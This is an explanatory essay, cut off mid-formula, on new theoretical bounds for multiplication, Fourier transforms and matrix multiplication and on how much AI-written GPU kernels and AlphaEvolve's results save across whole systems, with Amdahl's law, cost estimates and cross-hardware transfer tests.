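In October and November 2026, OpenAI published new bounds for three of the oldest problems in the theory of algorithms. The best earlier method for multiplying two n-bit integers took O(n log n) steps, and many experts thought that no method could do better. OpenAI's takes O(n (log n)^(1−ε)), with ε = 2^−182 in the first write-up. Leaving constants aside, the share of the work saved is

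1 − (log n)^(−ε) ≈ ε · ln(log n)

Suppose that log n is 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The length of the number would itself have roughly that many digits. Since the natural logarithm of 10^80 is 184 and ε is 1.6 × 10^−55, the method would save about 3 parts in 10^53.

The exponent soon grew. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such bounds, listed a claimed ε of 0.0016 on 12 October, six days after OpenAI released the result. 1337isnot1337, in *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, later raised it to 0.003, assuming that OpenAI's framework is right. That is more than 10^52 times the original ε, but for numbers of a billion bits, whose base-2 logarithm is about 30, it would save only 1% of the steps, again ignoring constants.

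*Long rational and Gaussian integer multiplication* (Spiizer and Steiner, 2026) helped users of large integers more, although it leaves the growth rate unchanged. It speeds up Toom–Cook multiplication, which splits each number into a few pieces, treats the pieces as the coefficients of a polynomial, multiplies the two polynomials' values at several points and reconstructs the answer from the products. Spiizer and Steiner use complex numbers for some of these points. The values at i and −i are complex conjugates, so one complex multiplication gives the products at both points. Their program is up to 29% faster than GMP, the standard library for large-integer arithmetic.

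The new four-piece version has the same leading coefficient in its operation count as the best earlier one, but in its basic step the number of divisions by numbers other than powers of two falls from four to one. Each of these divisions takes about four times as long as a multiplication. Theorists usually count each as a single operation, so the improvement does not appear in the leading term.

The Fourier transform result also improved quickly. OpenAI's first method saved a factor of (log n)^ε with ε = 10^−13. Cook had suggested that this saving might grow, and within seven weeks ε had reached about one half. The November paper proves that roughly n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method of this type can use substantially fewer. For a million samples, this lowers the logarithmic factor from about 20 to 4.5. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) therefore puts the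 largest possible gain at four to five times, ignoring constant factors. The theoretical model also doesn't count data movement, which takes up most of the time in real Fourier programs, and it allows multipliers that may be huge or numerically delicate. OpenAI gives neither a program nor explicit constants.

OpenAI proved in October that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4. The previous record, reached through slow progress, was about 2.3712. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a version of the October proof that covers every number system in which division works. Also in October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the older line of bounds by 0.000018, which would save 0.015% of the operations at size 4,096 if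 the constants were equal. It warns that the exponent alone does not determine a practical break-even size.

The November result was the bigger shock for theorists because it limits what any algorithm can do. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. In a concrete version of the theorem, according to Maier, any method of this kind needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. At n = 4,096 that is 67 million, about a thousandth of the school method's 69 billion.

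So better algorithms could greatly reduce the arithmetic at sizes people use, if anyone can find them, but memory access limits the speedup much more. In the H100 example, reading and writing the matrices takes 0.030 milliseconds, so even a method that spent no time on arithmetic would be at most 4.6 times as fast.

### Where the huge constants come from

The new algorithms save a little work by processing an enormous number of pieces together, and this saving has to exceed the work of arranging the pieces. Vitalik Buterin describes how this works for integers. The usual fast methods split each number into digits, apply a Fourier transform, and multiply the transformed digits one by one. The new method chooses a number of digits that is a product of different primes and arranges the digits in a grid with one dimension for each prime. It then carries out matching steps in all the dimensions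 at once. This takes slightly less work than doing them in turn, but only if there are many dimensions and many such groups of steps to process in one batch.

Each prime can appear only once, so the grid grows very quickly. The product of the first 20 primes is about 5.6 × 10^26, so even 20 dimensions would require a transform with that many digits. The larger primes also require slower versions of the Fourier transform. This overhead determines how much of the saving remains, and *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (2026) notes that ε rises as the overhead falls, which is how the online contributors could improve it so fast. The new method builds on one that Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021, which was already impractical because its recursion begins only with numbers of at least 2^(1729^12) bits.

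Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, makes the cost visible for matrices. OpenAI's October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist without writing them down, and Pass constructs them. The basic tool obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications. It encodes the polynomials so that most of the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves a gap in the combined output, and it fits one more product into the gap. The encoded polynomials are slightly longer than the originals, which eats up part of the gain. With a given c, the construction can reach any exponent above

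(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

Setting c = 10 is enough to beat the record that stood before OpenAI's results. But each use of the tool gains only a factor of 1 + 2/c, so Pass applies it in 2d separate variables and over many rounds. Getting close to the exponent in the table takes more variables and more rounds. Each remaining polynomial product then takes on the order of L^(6d) matrix multiplications, where L is the length of the polynomials. With L = 33 and d = 10, that is about 10^91. All of this work belongs to a single step of the algorithm, equivalent to Strassen's use of 7 multiplications in place of 8. The method saves nothing unless the matrix is large enough to be divided up for that step, and Pass describes the constants as enormous and the algorithm as galactic.

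### From galactic to usable

Harvey has little patience with people who mock the size of ε. Martin Fürer's 2007 improvement to integer multiplication, the first in 36 years, was smaller than a factor of log log n, and the later improvements up to 2021 were much smaller still. The new factor of (log n)^ε is exponentially larger than any of these, whatever the value of ε. Harvey is right by the standard the field has always used, but that standard compares improvements in the limit, as n grows without bound. With ε = 2^−182, (log n)^ε exceeds log log n only when log log n passes about 8 × 10^56.

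Someone who wants to use an algorithm needs to know its break-even point, the input size above which it beats existing methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both published satisfiability algorithms in October, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates break-even points for this problem. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm as published would beat the best known methods from about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower that to 2^420, still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For general formulas, the estimated break-even point is 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables.

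Each level of Anthropic's recursion squares the size of the problem but lowers the exponent in the running time only by a constant factor, and better constants can't change that. Majdoddin proves that, counting only the main term of the running time, no algorithm in a class covering all the known constructions of this type can give a speedup on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. For a method to be usable, its speedup would have to grow much faster with problem size, and that requires a new idea.

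For matrix multiplication, the route to practical use is easier to imagine. Engineers already run one or two levels of Strassen, so they could use a better small scheme with few additions and tolerable rounding errors. A 4 × 4 scheme with 42 multiplications, if there is one, would remove 14% of the multiplications that two levels of Strassen need. It would fit into software like FalconGEMM and be more useful to engineers than the exponent 9/4.

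Some of the newer bounds lower a power of n instead of a power of its logarithm, and these may be better candidates. One example on Big O Speedrun's list is 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. AI agents first lowered its exponent from 2 to 1.9992, and a few days later the best entry was 1.962. If the constants are equal, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.962 reduces the number of steps for a million numbers by a factor of 1.7. The old method is very simple, and a constant twice as large in the new method would cancel the gain.

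Buterin judges that most of these results look galactic, but not all. Cryptography is the place to look for exceptions. The most feared is an attack on elliptic curves, which protect many digital signatures, though it was still a rumour when Buterin wrote about it in December 2026. The attack would reportedly take about n^(1/3) steps, where n is the number of points on the curve, while the best general attack on ordinary computers takes about n^(1/2). The better exponent matters because the n in everyday use is already very large. A common choice is around 2^256, which would reduce 2^128 steps to about 2^85, or 7 trillion times fewer. Even if each step took a million times as long, the new attack would be far faster. Some systems now in use would then be within reach of a very expensive but practical attack.

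## Converting a component speedup into savings for the whole system

Most announced speedups apply to one component of a larger job. Training a model or answering a user's question involves many kernels, and the chips also spend time exchanging data and waiting for instructions. When one kernel gets faster, the rest of the job usually takes as long as before.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a component takes a share f of a job's time and becomes s times as fast. If the job took one hour, the other components still take 1 − f hours, and the improved one now takes f/s hours. The end-to-end speedup is therefore

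S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. The share of the total time saved has a simpler form:

R = 1 − 1/S = f · (1 − 1/s)

The fraction of time saved on the whole job, R, is the component's share of the original time, f, multiplied by the fraction of its own time that the component saves. R can't exceed f, however fast the component becomes. If several components improve, their savings add up, as long as each f is a share of the original time.

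Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job doesn't change, which isn't always true. A GPU often calculates while it exchanges data with other GPUs, and if the exchange takes longer than the calculation, a faster kernel just leaves the GPU idle for longer. The law can also underestimate a gain, for example when a new kernel uses less memory and lets a server handle more requests at once. An end-to-end measurement is better than the formula, but often isn't available.

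### AlphaEvolve's figures

For one of AlphaEvolve's kernels, Google published both the component speedup and the whole-job saving, so a reader can work out the missing share. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. If 23% means a speedup of 1.23×, the kernel takes 18.7% less time, and

f = 0.01 / 0.187 = 5.3%

If the 23% speedup means 23% less time, f, the kernel's share of training time, is 4.3%. The rounding of the 1% saving matters more than this ambiguity. Any saving from 0.5% to 1.5% would round to 1%, which puts f between 2.7% and 8.0% for a speedup of 1.23×. The central estimate for that speedup is about 5%, so even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only that much.

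Novikov and colleagues report the 23% as an average "across all kernels", and a plain average doesn't weight each case by the time it takes. If the cases that take most of the time sped up by only 10%, the kernel's share of training time would be 11%. The estimate of 5% is therefore approximate, but it is far below the share of training time spent on matrix multiplication. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) profiled the training of a language model with 14 billion weights and found that matrix multiplication and attention took 64% of the time. A 1.23× speedup of all that work would save 12% of the training time, so AlphaEvolve's kernel must do only a small part of Gemini's matrix multiplication.

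Google's other kernel result has no whole-system figure. AlphaEvolve rewrote compiler-generated code for an attention kernel in a model that Google runs at large scale on GPUs. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each word in a text to the others. The paper gives a speedup of 32% for the kernel and 15% for the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, while the announcement by Novikov and colleagues gives "up to" 32.5% for the kernel. The review they published a year later doesn't give the effect on the whole model either.

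Without knowing attention's share of the total running time, a reader can only calculate the savings for different possible shares. A speedup of 1.325× saves 24.5% of the kernel's time. That is 2.5% of the total if attention takes 10% of the time, and 7.4% if it takes 30%. The share rises with the length of the text, because the time spent on attention grows faster than the time spent on most other steps. In one profile of a 70-billion-weight model answering requests, Agarwal and colleagues found that four matrix multiplication kernels took 82.8% of the time, and that all matrix multiplication and attention together took 85.9%. Attention therefore took at most 3.1%, and AlphaEvolve's speedup would have saved less than 0.8% of the total.

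Speeding up a component saves little if it accounts for a tiny share of the total running time. AMD's *When a Faster Kernel Doesn’t Speed Up Serving* describes a conventional change that stores some of the data for attention in 8 bits instead of 16. The attention kernel took 34% less time per call, but attention accounted for only about 0.016% of GPU time in that test, so the change saved less than 0.01% of total GPU time.

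The 0.7% saving from the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres is already a whole-system figure, so multiplying it by a component's share of total computing would understate it. The rule recovers 0.7% of all computing resources, not 0.7% of the idle ones, so a fleet of 100,000 machines gains the equivalent of 700. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if its processors are idle, and the new rule leaves fewer machines in that state. Google first tested the rule in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then applied it to the whole fleet and measured the result.

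The scheduler's 0.7% saving is probably worth more than the kernel's 1%, because it applies to Google's whole fleet and the kernel's applies only to Gemini's training. If all of Google's computing costs the same per unit, that training would have to use over 70% of the fleet for the kernel's saving to be worth more. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeats the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures without new measurements, and nobody outside Google can check them.

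### How much time new kernels can reach

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know how much of a typical workload AI-written kernels could improve. They profiled seven workloads on Nvidia A100 GPUs and separated the operations that highly optimized libraries already handle, such as matrix multiplication and attention, from simpler ones that a new kernel might speed up. They then projected an overall saving for five of the workloads:

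| Workload | Share within reach | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion weights, answering | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Language model, 14 billion weights, training | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Language model, 14 billion weights, answering | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Recommender system, training | 41.9% | 6.2% |
| Recommender system, answering | 58.2% | 8.6% |

The projections multiply the share by the success rate and by the fraction of time a successful kernel saves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat the best available baseline on 5 of 12 recommender kernels, with a median speedup of 1.552×, so the projected saving is 58.2% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.6%. The projections for language models use the same success rate and speedup, although both come from recommender kernels. With the figures the paper took from KernelBench, a 37% success rate and a 1.235× speedup, the projected savings for language models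 fall to between 0.6% and 1.2%.

Recommender systems have more to gain because they spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables. GPT-5.6's best kernel performed eight of these lookups and joined their results in a single step, and it ran 6.9 times as fast as the baseline. Language models offer fewer opportunities for this kind of speedup.

AI search in general could save more than these shares suggest, though. The classification treats matrix multiplication and attention as already optimal, but AlphaEvolve sped up both, and FalconGEMM's gains also came from matrix multiplication. The profiles cover one type of GPU and one batch size per workload, so they are best treated as a warning that speeding up the simpler kernels that fill most benchmarks may save little across the whole system.

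### FastKernels

A direct test is to put the new kernels into complete models and time the models. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 384 tasks from 47 model architectures. The tasks are 108 single operations, 155 groups of merged operations, 74 whole layers and the 47 complete models. The baselines are kernels from production software such as vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They are much harder to beat than the uncompiled PyTorch programs in KernelBench.

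Testing agents on the whole benchmark would have cost too much, so the researchers chose 11 models covering all eight of its categories and asked five agents to write 132 kernels for those models. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. KDA and AKO add planning and review steps around the same Claude model that Claude Code used, and both did well in a kernel-writing contest. The fifth agent is Dr. Kernel, the smaller, specialized model mentioned earlier. The five agents used 6,900 agent-hours and 42 billion tokens in total, and Claude Code, KDA and AKO typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each kernel.

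Given that much time, four of the five agents clearly beat the production kernels in isolated tests, with geometric mean speedups from about 1.6× for single operations to 6.6× for whole layers. In May 2026, the first version of *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the best agent, Codex, reached only 0.94× production speed. The tasks and baselines had changed too, so the difference doesn't measure the agents' progress alone, but a kernel result even a few months old may be badly out of date.

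The researchers then put each agent's winning kernels into the models. A kernel won if it was correct and, on average over its test cases, at least as fast as the production kernel. Each agent supplied two sets, one with every kernel written separately and one with the larger kernels built on its finished smaller ones. With five agents and 11 models, that made 110 combinations. Only 22 worked unchanged, while 72 crashed the model and 16 gave outputs that differed too much from the original's.

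After a failure, the researchers removed the kernel responsible and tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The table gives the results for the separately written kernels:

| Agent | Single operations | Merged operations | Whole layers | End to end | Models working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 1.84× | 3.35× | 6.48× | 1.15× | 7 of 11 |
| Claude Code | 1.81× | 2.66× | 4.74× | 1.09× | 6 of 11 |
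| KDA | 1.64× | 2.56× | 3.05× | 1.13× | 11 of 11 |
| Codex | 1.62× | 2.87× | 2.92× | 0.96× | 5 of 11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93× | 0.59× | 0.97× | 0.98× | 9 of 11 |

The best average end-to-end speedup was 1.25×, from AKO's second set. The averages include only the models that worked, so this one covers nine models, while KDA's 1.13× covers all 11. They also weight each category of model equally, which is sensible for a benchmark, but the language-model results are more relevant to a company that mainly serves chatbots. Those results all stayed within 6% of production speed.

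The ranking also changed. Claude Code matched or beat KDA at all three levels of the isolated tests, but KDA came first on the leaderboard and Claude Code's two entries came eighth and ninth out of ten. The leaderboard score multiplies speedup, correctness and the share of models that work. KDA's better entry scored 1.11 and Claude Code's scored 0.35, mostly because KDA's kernels worked in every model. Leaving all the production kernels in place would score about 1.0 by this formula, and only KDA's two entries did better.

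This is a harsh way to judge the other agents. A company could use Claude Code's kernels in the six models where they worked and keep the production kernels elsewhere. The agents also had only the isolated tests to guide them, and might have avoided many of the crashes if they could have run the full models.

### Why the gains shrank

KDA's results help to isolate the effect of time share, because the researchers kept nearly all its kernels (338 of 364, counting each kernel once for every model that uses it). Yet KDA increased the throughput (work done per second) of Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model, by only 1% to 2%. Failed kernels can't explain much of the gap between this gain and the average speedup of kernels tested in isolation. That average counts every kernel equally, however little time it takes in the model, so large gains on minor operations raise the average without saving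 much time.

The other agents had far more kernels removed. Across all five agents, 940 of 1,560 kernels remained. The researchers identified a cause for 245 of the removals, and most of these kernels had encountered conditions that the isolated tests didn't include.

- **Unexpected inputs.** About half, 127 kernels, crashed on inputs the model produced while running. The isolated tests used at most five cases per operation, but some operations meet thousands of different input sizes in use.
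- **Compiler conflicts.** Another 84 didn't work with torch.compile, which production software relies on. Some called C++ code that the compiler couldn't analyze, and others assumed a fixed number of requests when the number varies from moment to moment.
- **Wrong outputs.** A further 27 ran but gave wrong results inside the model. In one case, an image generator produced only textures.

The remaining seven either hung or failed to load.

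Kernels can also conflict with each other. When an agent writes a layer's kernel separately, it tests the kernel with the production versions of the smaller operations in that layer. After the agents' own versions replaced these, 26 of 71 winning layer kernels stopped giving correct answers. One of Claude Code's kernels for YOLOv10, a model that detects objects in images, still worked, but its speedup fell from 30.3× to 7.2×. Writing the layers on top of the finished smaller kernels solved much of this problem and raised the number of correct winning layers from 45 to 80.

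Some models became slower. KDA's second set of kernels reduced the throughput of OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, to 0.62× the original, although each one had matched or beaten its production counterpart. Amdahl's law can't explain this, because it doesn't allow a slowdown when every component is at least as fast as before. One possible explanation is that a kernel qualified on its average performance over a few input sizes and could still be slower on the size the model uses most.

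The largest end-to-end gains were 2.2× on YOLOv10, 1.7× on OpenFold3 and 1.5× on GLA, a language model with an unusual form of attention. The new kernels accounted for much of the running time in these models. For YOLOv10, the best throughput gain was only 1.32×, so much of the 2.2× must come from shorter waits for individual results. Someone who processes images in bulk would see a gain closer to 1.32×.

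Engineers have probably also given these models less attention than mainstream chatbots. The researchers' own baseline code for the benchmark roughly matched vLLM on ordinary language models, but it was three to four times as fast as the available code for Pi0, a robot-control model. Popularity doesn't fully explain the results, though, because KDA raised the throughput of Qwen3-VL, a 235-billion-weight model that also handles images and video, by 13% to 14%.

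Baseten's *Agentic kernels in production* reports a similar pattern. It describes a system that writes kernels and tests them in the software Baseten uses to serve customers' models. Baseten reports latency improvements of 42.3% and 15.2% on two image generators, but only 5.5% more tokens per second on a language model. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in good results, but the language model figure agrees well with the FastKernels results.

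### From a faster system to money saved

An end-to-end speedup still isn't an amount of money. To estimate the saving, multiply the fraction of time saved by the chip-hours that the affected workload uses, the gain's useful life and the price of a chip-hour. Then subtract what the improvement costs:

Net saving = H · a · (1 − 1/S) · L · p − (C_search + C_review + C_maintenance · L)

H is the number of chip-hours the fleet uses per year, a is the share of those hours that the improvement affects, L is the useful life in years, and p is the price per chip-hour. The costs include finding the improvement, reviewing and testing it, and maintaining it each year.

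The useful life of an optimized kernel is easy to overestimate. The kernel loses its value when the company replaces the model or the chip, or when the standard library becomes as fast. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues compared two releases of vLLM that came out 127 days apart. On the B200, the median model gained 7% in throughput from the upgrade alone, and one model became 2.8 times as fast. A private kernel that beats the old release by 2% might be slower than the new one, and it could also make upgrading harder.

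The search is often the smaller part of the cost. KDA used about 2,500 agent-hours and 22 billion tokens to write both its sets of kernels, but most of the tokens were stored text that the system reread, which AI companies usually charge less for. Codex got fairly similar results in the isolated tests with 320 agent-hours. Engineers then have to find out which kernels crash, and the FastKernels results suggest this can take a lot of work.

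Suppose a company rents 10,000 GPUs and wants to speed up the language model that 40% of them run. All the figures here are assumptions, not market prices:

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours per year | 87.6 million |
| Share running the model | 40% |
| End-to-end speedup | 1.02× |
| Useful life | 9 months |
| Price per GPU-hour | $2 |
| Search | $50,000 |
| Review and testing | $150,000 |
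| Maintenance | $100,000 per year |

The model uses 35 million GPU-hours a year. A speedup of 1.02× saves 1.96% of them, or about 687,000 a year. Over nine months it saves 515,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.03 million. The search, review and maintenance cost $275,000, so the company saves about $755,000.

Treating a 2× speedup of the kernels as a 2× speedup of the model would have predicted a gross saving of $26 million, about 25 times too much. The net saving also depends heavily on how long the kernels stay in use. If a new release replaced them after three months, it would fall to about $119,000.

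The calculation also assumes that the company can use the time it saves. If it rents GPUs by the hour, it can rent fewer. If it owns them, it saves a little on electricity, but otherwise saves money only by giving them other work or buying fewer later. A company whose GPUs already sit idle for part of the day may gain very little.

Fleet size matters so much because the costs of search and review hardly depend on it, while the savings grow in proportion to it. Under the same assumptions, the company would break even at about 2,700 GPUs, and with fewer it would lose money even though the kernel was faster.

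A gain of 1% can be worth having at Google's scale. A training run that uses 50,000 chips for 100 days takes 120 million chip-hours. Saving 1% frees 1.2 million chip-hours, worth $2.4 million at $2 each, and the run finishes a day earlier. Later runs that use the same kernel can benefit too. This calculation doesn't show how 1% compares with the progress that researchers make in a normal year.

The search may also replace work that engineers would otherwise have done. Novikov and colleagues write in the paper that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize the kernel from several months of engineering to days, though in their announcement they give the engineering time as weeks. Saving even weeks of skilled labour would be noticeable, and a company that would have done the work anyway can count that as a further benefit.

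For a university group with eight GPUs, a 1% gain would free about 700 GPU-hours a year, worth $1,400 at the same price. That wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time, so a small group will usually benefit only if someone else adds the faster kernel to a shared library.

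## Testing the gain on other hardware and other workloads

An automated search keeps whatever scores best on the machine and inputs that its evaluator uses, so the winning program can depend on details of both. In the encryption work on Google's TPU v5e chip, for example, Gorantala and colleagues listed the chip's memory sizes and speeds in the prompt and scored each candidate by its running time on that chip. One change cut the time from 10 to 7.8 milliseconds by handling eight rounds of a loop together and reusing data that the program had previously loaded every round. This worked because the data, at 3.51 megabytes, fitted in the chip's fast memory. In another operation, splitting a table of numbers in two led Google's compiler to use the chip's registers better. A chip with less fast memory might lose the first gain, and a new compiler release might cancel the second.

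Code can fit one input size, for instance if its block size divides that size exactly. A scheduling rule can fit the mix of jobs in one data centre. DeepMind deliberately tailored algorithms to particular hardware when it ran AlphaTensor separately for an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU.

### Specialization and overfitting

A program that fits its setting closely may be what the user needs, if it relies on something that is also true of the user's real work. Such a program is specialized, while one that relies on something true only of the test is overfitted. Running the program on the same machine with new inputs of the same kind shows which it is. If the gain disappears, the search has overfitted. If the gain disappears only on other machines or other kinds of input, the program is specialized, and its value depends on how much of the user's work matches the original machine and inputs, and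 for how long.

The encryption project's faster loop relies on the size of the encryption parameters, which changes only when someone changes the settings. But the evaluator at first checked only some values of a small lookup table, so a program could pass and still be wrong on the rest. The team had to extend the check to every value.

*Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. Rules evolved with language models clearly beat hand-designed ones on the kind of problem they were trained on, but most did not generalize to other mixes of item sizes. Two of the evolved rules ranked eighth and tenth on average across the whole benchmark. A company could still benefit from such a rule if its items resemble the training data, but otherwise it might do better with a hand-designed one.

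### The same kernel on another chip

The cleanest measurements of transfer come from human-written kernels. In *GPU Goldmines*, Sharma, Levine and colleagues (2026) studied kernels for WebGPU, a standard that lets web pages use GPUs from different makers. For 16-bit numbers, their basic matrix multiplication kernel has 1,737 valid combinations of tile sizes and similar settings. They timed every combination on GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple and so found the fastest one for each GPU and matrix size.

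A setting tuned for one GPU kept 77% of the best possible speed on another, on average, so the job took 30% longer than necessary. In the worst case, the setting kept 40% and the job took 2.5 times as long. Settings transferred much better for large inputs, keeping 89% of the best speed with 4,096 rows but only 68% to 72% with the 32 or 64 rows typical of a short chat message. Large matrices ran fastest with large tiles on every GPU, while the best choice for small ones varied. Settings for multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, which is limited mainly by memory speed, kept 95%.

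The results for AI-written kernels are more mixed. The *KernelBench* paper (2025) ran the same kernels on Nvidia's H100 and the older A100. For problems involving chains of operations, the best model's kernels were correct and faster than PyTorch in 42% of cases on the H100 and 38% on the A100. Those shares are close, but they don't show how much each kernel's speedup changed between the two GPUs.

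Wang and colleagues compared individual kernels on six Nvidia GPUs and timed PyTorch again on each. A typical kernel's best speedup was 2.15 times its worst, and in the most extreme case the ratio was 21.4. The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20. That range may overstate the differences in performance, because the median speedup across all the results was 1.0008×, so a tiny change could move many kernels from just above 1 to just below it. Some of the variation also comes from PyTorch, whose own kernels may suit one chip better than another.

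For robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues took kernels that their search had tuned on an H100 and timed them on two other Nvidia GPUs. These are some of the speedups over uncompiled PyTorch:

| Kernel | H100 | RTX 4090 | A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40× | 4.39× | 4.28× |
| Linear layer with ReLU | 2.65× | 2.75× | 1.77× |
| Block of an image classifier (ResNet) | 2.49× | 1.34× | 1.40× |
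| Pooling, backward pass | 1.14× | 0.92× | 0.77× |

The paper lists twelve kernels. Without LayerNorm, whose baseline it describes inconsistently, the geometric mean speedup falls from 1.67× on the H100 to 1.56× and 1.48× on the other two devices. The average loss is modest, but a ResNet kernel lost most of its gain and a pooling kernel became slower than PyTorch.

The researchers also tested the kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. The ResNet kernel kept its advantage, even though it transferred badly to other GPUs. The linear kernel did worse on new sizes, even though it was slightly better on the RTX 4090 than on the H100. Kernels therefore need separate tests on new input sizes and new hardware.

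*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its programs, optimized for an A100, had mean speedups between 2.38× and 3.85× on other Nvidia GPUs. A few very large values raise these means. The maximum on the H100 was 368×, which alone would add about 1.5 to that GPU's mean if the mean covers all 250 KernelBench problems. *CudaForge* (2025) examined the ten largest speedups CUDA-L1 had reported and found that nine involved no custom kernel. One of them came from the diagonal-matrix task with the wasteful baseline. Leaving out useless work helps on any chip, so this kind of gain should transfer much better than a gain from a well-chosen tile size, but it also depends most on a weak baseline.

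### Running the search again

When a kernel's speedup does not carry over well to a new chip, its owner can repeat the search on that chip. Lange and colleagues estimate that optimizing one kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs. At that price, a company could afford a separate kernel for each important chip and input size, but it would have to test and maintain them all.

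*Ave* (2026) describes a system whose developers added support for Nvidia's Hopper chips and then repeated the optimization on an H200. The new kernels ran at 0.98× to 1.00× the speed of expert-written libraries on matrix multiplication, attention and a third common operation.

Moving to a different manufacturer can be harder. *KernelGenBench* gave agents the same 110 PyTorch operations on six companies' platforms. All the kernels were written in Triton, which has compilers for many chips. An earlier benchmark, MultiKernelBench, covered Nvidia, Huawei and Google chips but used a different language for each, so it is hard to separate the effect of the chip from that of the language.

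Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved between 83% and 96% of the tasks on every platform. AutoKernel, an agent specialized in kernels, solved 87% on Nvidia with GLM-5.0, 53% to 64% on four other platforms and only 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX. Correct kernels could still be slow. Claude Code's averaged 0.86× the speed of the existing code on Nvidia but 0.18× on one unnamed platform. Claude Code also used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on Nvidia. Some of the difficulty came from the chips' software. For example, the compiler for Moore Threads chips repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. These figures probably understate what agents can do with newer models and more time, since each task had a 30-minute limit.

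### Magellan's compiler rules

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. As it does so, it decides which function calls to inline, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make the program faster and sometimes smaller, but too many copies make it larger. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write new inlining rules for the LLVM compiler. A separate check ensures that each inlining step is valid, so a bad rule can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect.

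The search for a better rule used one of Google's internal search applications as its test program. After a day and a half, the best rule made this program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The team then tried the rule on versions of the application from four consecutive months and got reductions between 5.75% and 5.95%. On more than ten other production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%. The gain did not shrink on programs that the search had not used, which is strong evidence against overfitting. But all the programs came from Google, so it would still be useful to test the rule on code written elsewhere. A neural network that Google had trained about two years earlier averaged 8.52% on the same programs, so the new rule was only a small improvement on what Google already had.

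The evidence on speed is much weaker. The best rule for speed beat LLVM's by 0.61%, but the team measured this only on clang, the same program the search had used. The search tried 40 settings in each round and timings are noisy, so choosing the best result may have exaggerated the gain. The hold-out tests for size don't support the speed figure.

The team also applied Magellan to a contest problem about dividing a neural network among many chips. The search used the contest's 5 public cases, and the team scored the result on 20 private cases, where it did about as well as the top entries.

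### AlphaDev's routines in lists of other lengths

*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* tested lists of different lengths and orders. Merge sort halves a list repeatedly, sorts the pieces and merges them. With AlphaDev's routines for six, seven and eight numbers, it ran at least 1.5 times as fast on random and nearly sorted lists and at least twice as fast on sorted ones. The baseline split every list down to single numbers, whereas good libraries switch to a simpler method for short pieces, so ordinary routines for short lists would have produced some of this gain.

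The quicksort results show how test sizes can mislead. On sorted lists of 10,000 numbers, the routines for three to five numbers worked best, with a speedup of 1.5×. From 25,000 to a million numbers, the routines for six to eight were generally better, and the study concludes that these suit longer lists. But the difference may instead come from how the lists divide. On a sorted list, this quicksort cuts each piece roughly in half and calls a routine only when the piece's length matches exactly. A list of 10,000 shrinks to pieces of 9 or 10 and then 4 or 5, so it skips the larger routines. All the tested lengths from 25,000 upwards happen to shrink to pieces of 6 to 8. A list of 150,000 would also go from 9 or 10 to 4 or 5, so the larger routines would hardly ever run.

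The tests used one AMD processor and, unlike DeepMind's own timings, did not compare types of number.

### When a mixed result pays

Suppose a new kernel takes 30% less time on one input shape and 10% more on all the others. If the favoured shape accounts for a share p of the old running time, the new running time, as a fraction of the old, is

0.70·p + 1.10·(1 − p) = 1.10 − 0.40·p

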